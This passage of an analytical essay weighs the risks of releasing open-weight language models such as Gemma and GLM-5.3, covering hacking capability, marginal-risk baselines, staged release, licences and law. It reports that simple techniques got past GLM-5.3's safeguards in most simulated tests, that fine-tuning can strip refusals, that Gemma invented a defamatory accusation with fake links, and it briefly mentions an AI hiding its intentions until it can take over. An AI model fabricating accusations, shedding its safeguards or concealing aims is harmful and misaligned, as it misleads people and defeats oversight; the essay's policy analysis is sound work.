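In his view, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, removed this deterrent. He says fine-tuning it to agree to any request should be trivial, and an attacker can run it privately on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expects compressed versions to need less equipment, and criminals to start selling access to such models as they already sell stolen passwords. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that other security researchers are also worried, because the model makes advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain.

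Saxe has no measurements of the deterrent. He cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who used Claude for attacks, so logging evidently did not deter everyone. But Anthropic could publish those reports because the attackers used its service. If they had used a downloaded model, defenders would have had to reconstruct the campaigns from traces left on the victims' machines.

A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that attackers had not made more use of DeepSeek's earlier open models. He suggested that large models are difficult to set up, and that attackers who rent them from a hosting company can once again be monitored. If he is right, the small size of Gemma-style models counts against releasing them. A model with 31 billion parameters is far less capable than GLM-5.2, but a person can run it at home on one graphics card, without a hosting company that might keep logs. The deterrence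 argument against small models therefore becomes stronger as they become more capable.

Saxe does not want open models banned. He thinks it is too late for that. He also objects to the restrictions on Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, because they kept it from defenders while attackers were getting GLM-5.2. He wants to give security teams and the firms that supply them access to the best closed models, even if some attackers also get access.

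### What Google could withdraw from AI Studio

In late 2025 Google had to deal with a defamation complaint about Gemma after many people had already downloaded the model. Defamation is far milder than anything Amodei fears, but the practical problem was the same.

On 30 October Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Someone had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, and the model had replied with an invented story of sexual misconduct during an election campaign, with links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn (2025) states that there was never such an accusation. She repeated what she had told a Google executive at a hearing the day before, "Shut it down until you can control it," and demanded that the company remove the defamatory material from Gemma.

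Google replied on X without directly addressing the letter. Android Authority reports that the company had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, a use it had never intended. Google took Gemma off the site. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*.

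The weights stayed in circulation. Blackburn wrote to Pichai again on 21 November, and *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) quotes her complaint that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She argued that Google had not contained the model, because removing it from AI Studio would not stop those developers. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though that figure presumably counts downloads, not people.

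Blackburn demanded the usual remedies, which fit open-weight models poorly. The model composes its answers token by token, so a false story like this one is probably not stored in the weights as a passage that an engineer could find and delete. Google could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace the old copies or shut them down. Blackburn noted that Gemini invented no accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem.

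Google never tried to recall the weights, so nobody knows how well a recall would have worked. It did close a Google website where ordinary users could type questions to Gemma, which was sensible because they were the people most likely to mistake the model's made-up claims for facts. Controlling the most convenient route may help a lot when the harm is a false answer given to a casual user. It would help much less against someone who wanted harmful output, because he could download the weights.

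### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Two months after Amodei's statement, Anthropic published its most detailed case for concern, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with Anthropic's decision that spring to give Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The model could write complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability and wanted defenders to use it first. The teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

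They write that the models they were waiting for arrived about five months later. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, has strong abilities of the same kind, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests. They conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but add that defenders can use it too.

Z.ai released its model with weak safeguards, and because it also published the weights, other people could have changed even strong ones. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers made an altered version of the model that refused less and still did most of its normal work. A developer with Google's experience might build stronger safeguards, but people could still alter them once the weights were public.

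Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is useful. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already published its own assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite in support. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a more reassuring result from joint American and British tests in July of another Chinese open model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20.

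The Glasswing story supports holding a model back, since defenders used the time to find thousands of flaws. But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and the figure of 10,000 doesn't measure how many organisations were protected by August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The story also shows how briefly one company can delay the spread of an ability, since this one spread even though Anthropic kept its weights private throughout.

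### Today's small models and the practice of releasing them

None of this is direct evidence against Gemma. The GLM models that alarmed security researchers are much larger, and the eight data-centre chips in Saxe's estimate far exceed what a home computer has. Anyone who argues that Google should withdraw Gemma 4, or should never have released it, needs to show that this particular model carries a real marginal risk.

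The objection to the practice doesn't depend on such proof, because it concerns future releases. Critics expect that a model small enough to run on a laptop will one day be able to do what GLM-5.3 can do now, and they ask what would prevent its release. A laboratory with a popular series of open models has reasons to continue it. Developers have built products on the series and expect the next version, rivals are publishing their own models, and the previous release went well. The dangerous model may look like another upgrade. Google has promised to weigh benefits against risks, but it makes that judgement itself each time.

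An opponent of routine release could therefore accept every Gemma release so far and still want Google to say in advance what would make it stop releasing weights. Amodei's call for mandatory tests is one such demand.

### Replies to the case

Critics answer first that restraint by Western companies would achieve little, because the most capable open weights come from elsewhere. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it appeared in June 2026. That month, the security writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the dispute over who should get Mythos no longer mattered. He interprets a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer believe governments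 can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

Some signs suggest that Chinese laboratories can be cautious. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards, and planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote an AI governance researcher in Beijing who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai still published the weights, though, and Anthropic found the strengthened safeguards easy to get around. Amodei thinks that China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it too would suffer from an attack, but nobody has tested this.

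This reply is less convincing for small models than for large ones, because supporters of release cannot easily claim both that Gemma is the best model a laptop can run and that withholding it would make no difference.

Another reply, from Krikorian of Mozilla, is that account bans affect only a company's customers. But according to Saxe, attackers who wanted frontier ability had to become customers until June 2026, so bans and logs did affect them. Krikorian's point becomes stronger as open models approach the ability of the best closed ones, because attackers then have less reason to open an account. By the same reasoning, each strong open release weakens the controls on closed models, including those of companies that publish nothing.

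Finally, more than two years after Gemma's release, nobody has shown that a small open model caused a catastrophe. Opponents can say that they are worried about future models and that private use would hide the evidence. Both points are fair, but their argument would be weak if no number of years without a catastrophe could count against it. Amodei's 2023 forecast can be tested because it gave a date. Three years later, he still describes a model that helps make a pandemic weapon as a future possibility.

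Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that because open models have not yet caused a catastrophe, safety advocates should wait before pushing to restrict them. He thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly to small ones, and that the first harms from open models will be small. Most non-state biological attacks on the list he consulted killed nobody, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Once someone has killed two people with AI's help, he thinks governments will ban everything. Waiting would let safety advocates save their political influence for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI system that hides its intentions until it can take over.

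A ban imposed after a model causes alarm would stop the next release but leave all the earlier ones on people's disks. Alexander's plan is safe only if the models already published by then are not much more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm. He acknowledges that progress may be too fast for the plan to work. Biological attacks are so rare that there might be no attempt in the short time between a model that helps a little and a model that helps enormously.

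## Release on conditions: thresholds, staged access, licences and law

Many people in this debate take a position between routine release and keeping all models closed. They would let a developer publish weights if the evidence shows an acceptable risk, and otherwise have it wait or stop. Amodei's demand for tests before release fits this position, and so does Google's promise to share models only when it is confident that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Beyond the Binary* argues that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, whatever the developer's ideology or commercial interests.

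Few people would object to that, because it leaves open the difficult questions of what to compare the risk with, how much risk to accept, and what happens when a developer gets the answer wrong.

### Marginal risk

Most proposals start from marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), published six days after Google released the first Gemma, develops this idea. It points out that an open model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but the same information is already on the internet.

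They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse. One of their examples is sexual images of real people, altered without consent. Open image generators make these, not language models like Gemma, but the example shows how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
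2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People can fine-tune an image generator to depict one specific person, and anyone can then use the result without skill. There are real victims.
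5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition. The models run on a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading, though websites could remove versions made for this purpose.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better safeguards on future models, for instance, would do nothing about the models already released.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case, but not in automated searches for software flaws. They reason that hackers already had good tools for such searches, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open ones.

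That second conclusion has not held up well. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. By August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, researchers had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A release is permanent even if the marginal-risk assessment that justified it becomes outdated.

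The method was also never meant to decide releases by itself. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. None of those six could therefore show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

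For a small model, the result depends heavily on the attacker's resources. Gemma adds nothing for a hacker who can run GLM-5.3, but for one with a single gaming graphics card, the assessor should compare Gemma with other models of its size. The first of the six steps determines which comparison to use, because it requires the assessor to state what resources the attacker has.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who run whatever they can download, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like an AI developer's. They warn against treating these groups separately, because a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then run without knowing how the team did it.

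### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out its rules for severe risks. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, two weeks after Google launched Gemma 4 under the previous version. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the hacking level, for example, if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google has similar levels for weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and AI research, and has added some lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

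Google deems a model's risk acceptable if it reaches none of these levels, reasoning that such a model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a disaster. Google assesses the model as if it had no safeguards, and tries to give it the tools and computing power that a real user might add. Both choices suit open-weight models, whose safeguards other people can remove.

But it is unclear whether Gemma has to go through the full assessment. Google defines frontier models as those whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of its other models, and Gemma is weaker than Gemini by design. For other models, Google says only that it "may" check whether a full assessment is necessary. Google could therefore release a Gemma model without one and still comply with its own rules, though this doesn't mean that it has done so.

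Google can still release a model that reaches a misuse threshold if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations.

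Google's examples of safeguards are refusal training, monitoring, account moderation, patches for tricks that defeat refusals, identity checks, and rewards for reporting flaws. Only refusal training stays with a downloaded model, and Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard. If Google wanted to publish the weights of a model above a critical level, it could hardly argue that the safeguards would hold, so it would have to rely mainly on the comparison with other models.

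GLM-5.3 is a public model with strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, so under this rule Google could reason that a new open model with the same abilities would add little risk. But the rule does not require the two models to be the same size. If Google's model ran on a laptop, many people who cannot run GLM-5.3 would gain those abilities.

For models that reach a critical level for misuse, Google also recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing the weights. Published weights can't be protected this way, so Google allows weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Reaching a critical level therefore does not automatically bar a model from open release, but Google would also have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable.

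Google doesn't explain how it would weigh benefits against risks in such a case, or what evidence it would need. It says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" inside the company. It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

There are decent reasons for this looseness. Nobody knows how to convert test scores into expected deaths, so a precise rule would be precise about scores rather than harm. Google can also use its judgement to be more cautious than its tests require. But outsiders cannot tell whether Google has applied the framework well, because almost any decision about open weights would be consistent with it.

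Google's reasons for its security levels suggest how it might decide what to release. It warns that a leak of weights with a critical level of ability in biological or chemical weapons could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these threats are so hard to build. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to help against hacking. A deliberate release would put the same abilities in the same hands as a leak, so by Google's reasoning it should be much slower to publish a model that helps with biological weapons than one that helps with hacking.

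### The moving baseline

Google says in a footnote that it measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. That baseline doesn't change, but Google also considers other public models when it decides whether to accept a risk, and those models improve every few months.

Suppose people could score a model's usefulness to attackers from 0 to 100, and today's best open model scored 50. Every developer considers a release acceptable if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model already available. Developers then release five models.

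| Release | Score | Rise over the best earlier open model | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |

Every release passes, and together they raise the baseline by 15 points. If a developer had proposed the 65-point model at the start, the rule would have forbidden it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small additions lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "bad risk management policy" to base decisions about open weights on comparisons with earlier open releases. Mature safety-critical industries mostly avoid the problem, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), because they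 set their criteria in advance and judge every system against a stable baseline, whereas AI developers all use different baselines.

Competition makes the problem worse. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this standard "a moving target". It reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for everyone else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar objection to one company's marginal-risk clause, which lets the company's risk tolerance depend on what other companies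 do.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that the table describes a whole industry, which no single developer controls. If the fourth developer keeps its model private, attackers still have the model with 59 points, and somebody else will probably publish one with 62 before long. The developer gives up all the benefits of its release and makes the world safer for only a few months. This reply is good when rivals are close behind, but poor when the same laboratory makes all five releases or leads its class by a wide margin, as Google says it does among small models.

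Another reply is that defences improve too. Write *c* for the ability that open models give attackers and *r* for society's ability to withstand attacks, both in points. The danger depends on

$$c_n - r_n$$

after the *n*th release. If *r* also rises by 3 points between releases, the danger stays the same throughout the table. But the small-margin rule compares only $c_n$ with $c_{n-1}$, so it would approve the fifth release whether defences had improved by 15 points or by none. Anyone who relies on this reply has to measure the defences.

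Developers could partly repair the rule by freezing the baseline at a fixed date or excluding their own earlier models from it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total rise in capability and consider whether it has changed which threshold is appropriate.

### Absolute limits

A stricter remedy is an absolute limit on dangerous ability, above which a developer will not publish weights, whatever its competitors have done. A limit of 60 points would allow the first three releases in the table and rule out the last two.

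Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards or trained it for harm. They may release a yellow model only in stages or to approved users, and they must hold back a red one. Tse and colleagues argue that the limits should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can catch some misuse after release. The same model might therefore be acceptable behind a paid interface but too dangerous to offer for download.

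They also make the limit depend on how well society can defend itself, so a model that is red this year could be yellow later. The reverse can happen too. If a developer learns after publication that its model was red all along, all it can do is help others prepare.

Their framework is for models close to the frontier, and they think much weaker ones need only lighter checks. Most Gemma-style models would get the lighter checks today. The difficulty is that a developer has to run some of the heavier tests to find out when a small model needs more than that.

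The main argument against an absolute limit is that it loses much of its value once somebody else has published a model above it. A developer might still keep to its limit if its own model would be much easier to run, or if breaking the limit would encourage others to break theirs. The case for a limit also depends on the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks, so limits should refer to the absolute increase in harm. By that standard, developers have the strongest reason to set a firm limit for pandemic weapons and much less reason for spam.

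A company can also change its own limits whenever it wants. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes a developer that promised not to release a model with a high risk of contributing to a catastrophe, but later replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The company announced this change in its change log, but people who had relied on the earlier promise had no way to enforce it.

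### Staged release

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the organisations that would have to defend themselves against misuse, which it calls the "ecosystem", are ready.

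To answer the first question, the company tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. For Inkling, it mainly tested whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models, and concluded that they probably would not. It regarded that result as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since people can customise it and it accepts images and sound.

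The second question is whether organisations outside the company can repair their systems early or catch an attack in progress. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It suggests intermediate steps such as monitored access through an interface, fine-tuning on the developer's machines, and early access for vetted defenders. The evidence should justify each step, and the steps must come quickly enough for the defenders' lessons to remain relevant.

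Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026, for two weeks. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. However, Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on practice tasks in cybersecurity. The model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, compared with 24.4 per cent for its predecessor.

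Axios reports that during the delay, selected security partners had access to the model in controlled environments, and Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai's staff and their co-authors later wrote that vetted partners came first, then broader access, and the weights last. These stages must have overlapped or been very short, because customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding products and interface from the day of the announcement, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

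Defenders gained less from the two weeks than these measures suggest. Z.ai said that by 14 August its systems had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. It had made only 53 of them public, about 2 per cent, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. Some projects may have fixed their flaws quietly before the weights came out on 28 August, but two weeks is a short time to write and test so many fixes and persuade everyone to install them.

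Before finishing its safety checks, Z.ai had also announced roughly when it would publish the weights. By Thinking Machines' standard, developers should use evidence from one stage to decide whether to begin the next. Z.ai could have extended the delay if the checks had gone badly, but it gave no public indication of what result would have led it to do so. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, and neither has set a date for lifting the requirement.

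A laboratory could stage access to a small model at little cost. Google, for example, could offer each new Gemma model on its own servers for a month before publishing the weights. Users' complaints might reveal problems like the false accusation against Senator Blackburn in time for Google to retrain the model before release. Hosted access would reveal less about what attackers could do with altered weights. To learn more about that, Google would have to let outside testers fine-tune the model, either on Google's machines or under contract.

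### Licences and what they let a developer do

Gemma's terms banned a list of harmful uses until Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. The new licence mainly requires people to credit the source, according to Techzine's *Google lanceert Gemma 4 met een breed licentiemodel*.

Under the old terms, Google could treat a banned use as a breach of contract. If a company used Gemma for fraud, Google could tell it to stop, and sue if it refused. Under Apache 2.0, the same company would not break the licence by committing fraud, as long as it kept the required notices. Google would have to leave the fraud to the police or, if the company used a service such as Google Cloud, rely on that service's separate rules.

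How much Google gave up depends on how often it would have used its contractual rights. It is unclear whether Google ever enforced the old terms, and a private warning would have left no public trace. Such terms may also fail to prevent misuse. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used the model for Chinese military purposes anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

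Terms of this kind work best on people who can be identified and found. They may deter a legitimate company from a doubtful use, and they give its lawyers a reason to object. But lawyers for companies that never intended any harm must also work out what a vague prohibition covers and whether Google might change it. Google seems to have decided that lawful developers' confidence mattered more than a weak legal claim against criminals.

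Z.ai chose a middle option for GLM-5.3. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that companies selling access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set amount. A developer can identify large hosting companies, which have a business to lose, so this condition is more likely to work than a general ban on harmful use. It wouldn't affect an attacker who runs the weights on his own chips, and it would matter little for Gemma, which people can run without a host.

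### European law

The EU AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. Since August 2025, it has applied to general-purpose models, which include language models like Gemma. Under Article 53, a developer must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content.

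Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the copyright and training-summary requirements. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model freely. Apache 2.0 is a standard example of such a licence. It is debatable whether Gemma's old licence would have qualified, because it included a list of banned uses.

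The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against intrusion.

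Small models probably fall well below the presumption. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Gemma 4 would have to train on about 54 trillion tokens to reach it. For the larger gpt-oss model, OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. One such chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives

$$2.1 \times 10^6 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}$$

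even if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum throughout, which never happens.

Counting training operations works better for models trained from scratch than for models that learn from a larger one. Meta trained Muse Glimmer largely on the outputs of Muse Spark, so the computation used to train the smaller model understates the total behind its abilities. The Act's recitals include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but it is less clear how much of the larger model's training should count. The Commission could close this gap by using its power to designate smaller models, if someone identified a dangerous one in time.

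A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code describes open models as hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to focus on putting safeguards in place beforehand and on warning the people who build on their models.

### American federal policy

At the end of October 2026, the United States had no binding federal rules for the release of open weights. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary review system under which the government can access certain models up to 30 days before their release. The White House showed AI companies the details on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would not have to take part.

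The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House's planned AI review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Google's strongest models would very probably qualify. The government may therefore test a new Gemini but not a new Gemma, even though Gemini is the one Google can still correct or withdraw after release. Leaving Gemma out makes sense while small models are much weaker, since reviewers have limited time. It would make less sense to leave out an open model that was nearly as capable as the closed ones, and Xinhua reports that open models could face review later if they achieved a breakthrough.

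The administration has since sent mixed signals on open models. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios wrote that the White House appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. A few days later, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration's list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open weights.

On 29 September, six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies also committed to monitoring models during deployment, which Google can do for Gemini but not for a copy of Gemma on someone's laptop.

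Companies may face more pressure from laws that already exist. A federal task force is considering whether AI companies can be held responsible for wrongdoing under existing liability laws. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the task force must report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by early February 2027. If a court could hold Google liable for what other people do with an altered Gemma, the company would have a strong financial reason to test more thoroughly or to stop publishing weights.

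Some supporters of open models would rather reward careful releases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that there may be only a narrow range of capability in which a model is strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, who would have to be free to delay a release when a model failed.

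## How much frontier capability reaches a small open model

A limit on dangerous capability matters for Gemma only if Gemma comes near it. Google says it builds Gemma from the research and technology behind Gemini, which could mean anything from shared software to a smaller copy of Gemini. The Gemma technical reports narrow this down considerably, although Google has disclosed less about Gemma 4 than about Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

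### What Gemma takes from Gemini

Google mentions shared parts at nearly every stage of development.

- Tokenizer. Gemma 4 splits text into tokens with the same program as Gemini, which has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens.
- Architecture. Google wrote in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it had designed the family together with Gemini. It publishes the layout of Gemma's layers in detail, so this part is no secret.
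- Data. Google chose the mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles for Gemma 2 by running trials like those for the first Gemini, according to *Gemma 2* (2024).
- Training software. For the larger Gemma 4 models, Google used a technique from Gemini that keeps training going on fewer chips when some of them fail. It cuts an interruption from many minutes to a few seconds.
- Post-training. The Gemma 2 team followed Gemini's in including examples of hedging and refusal, which reduced made-up answers.

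The Gemma and Gemini teams also work together. In its report on the first Gemma, Google DeepMind thanked the Gemini team and the groups responsible for Gemini's safety, infrastructure and evaluation.

Most of this helps Google train a good small model cheaply and reliably, but it doesn't put anything Gemini has learned into Gemma. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which the EU AI Act requires, states that Gemma 4 is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so Google did not produce its weights by cutting down Gemini or by continuing to train Gemma 3.

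Later in the same document, however, Google says it used the Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data (training text written by an AI model) and may also have used fine-tuned versions of internal models. So Gemma 4 learned from Gemini 3's output, but Google doesn't say how much of the training data Gemini wrote or on what subjects.

### Distillation

A developer can also transfer ability from a large model (the teacher) to a small one (the student) by distillation. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, either alongside its finished text or instead of it.

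1. The developer runs a text through the teacher, which calculates a probability for every token that might come next.
2. The student calculates its own probabilities for the same place in the same text.
3. The developer measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. A training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the process moves to the next token.

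The measure in the third step is called cross-entropy. In simpler notation, the formula in *Gemma 2* is

$$L = -\sum_{i} t_i \log s_i$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $i$, and $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities the teacher and student assign to that token given the text so far.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", there are only three possible next tokens, and the original text continues with "cup". Ordinary training uses only that continuation, so its target is a probability of 1 for "cup" and 0 for the other two tokens. In both ordinary training and distillation, each training step changes a token's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

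| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| sink | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

With natural logarithms, the student's loss against the teacher is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.02$$

The distillation loss would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Ordinary training lowers the student's probability for "mug" because the author happened to write "cup", whereas distillation raises it because the teacher was trained on enough text to give "mug" a reasonable probability. The student therefore gets more information from each token than the text alone contains.

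Google turned to distillation because small models were gaining little from extra text. The Gemma 2 team noted that developers were training small models on up to 15 trillion tokens to gain less than one or two per cent. In a trial, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once by distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

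Google DeepMind distilled the two smaller Gemma 2 models and trained the largest, with 27 billion parameters, from scratch. The Gemma 2 report doesn't name the teacher, but it says an earlier distillation trial copied the size ratio of the "target distillation from 27B to 9B". This suggests that the 9-billion-parameter model's teacher was about as large as the biggest Gemma 2, rather than a frontier model. In that generation, distillation during pre-training may have transferred very little directly from the best Gemini model.

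Google distilled every Gemma 3 model. To save work, it sampled 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescaled the remaining ones to sum to one. In the second stage of training, it used a large instruction-tuned teacher, which it also did not name.

Researchers had often found that a small student model does better with a small teacher. The Gemma 3 team found this held for short training runs, but in longer ones the student did better with the larger teacher. Google trains its small models for a very long time, so improvements in its large models should make the small ones better too. This supports opponents of routine release, who expect each Gemma to inherit more capability as Gemini advances.

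For Gemma 4, Google says only that both stages of training were similar to Gemma 3's. It doesn't mention distillation, a teacher or the number of training tokens. Google probably distilled these models too, perhaps from a Gemini 3 model, but outsiders can't confirm that. Meta has been more open about Muse Glimmer, whose teacher was Muse Spark.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Google tested Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, alongside Gemini 2.0 Pro, released as an experimental version a month earlier. The scores, out of 100, show which abilities the small model had and which it lacked.

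| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| Unpublished mathematics problems (HiddenMath) | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Answers based on a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 74.9 | 82.8 |
| Questions across many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 67.5 | 79.1 |
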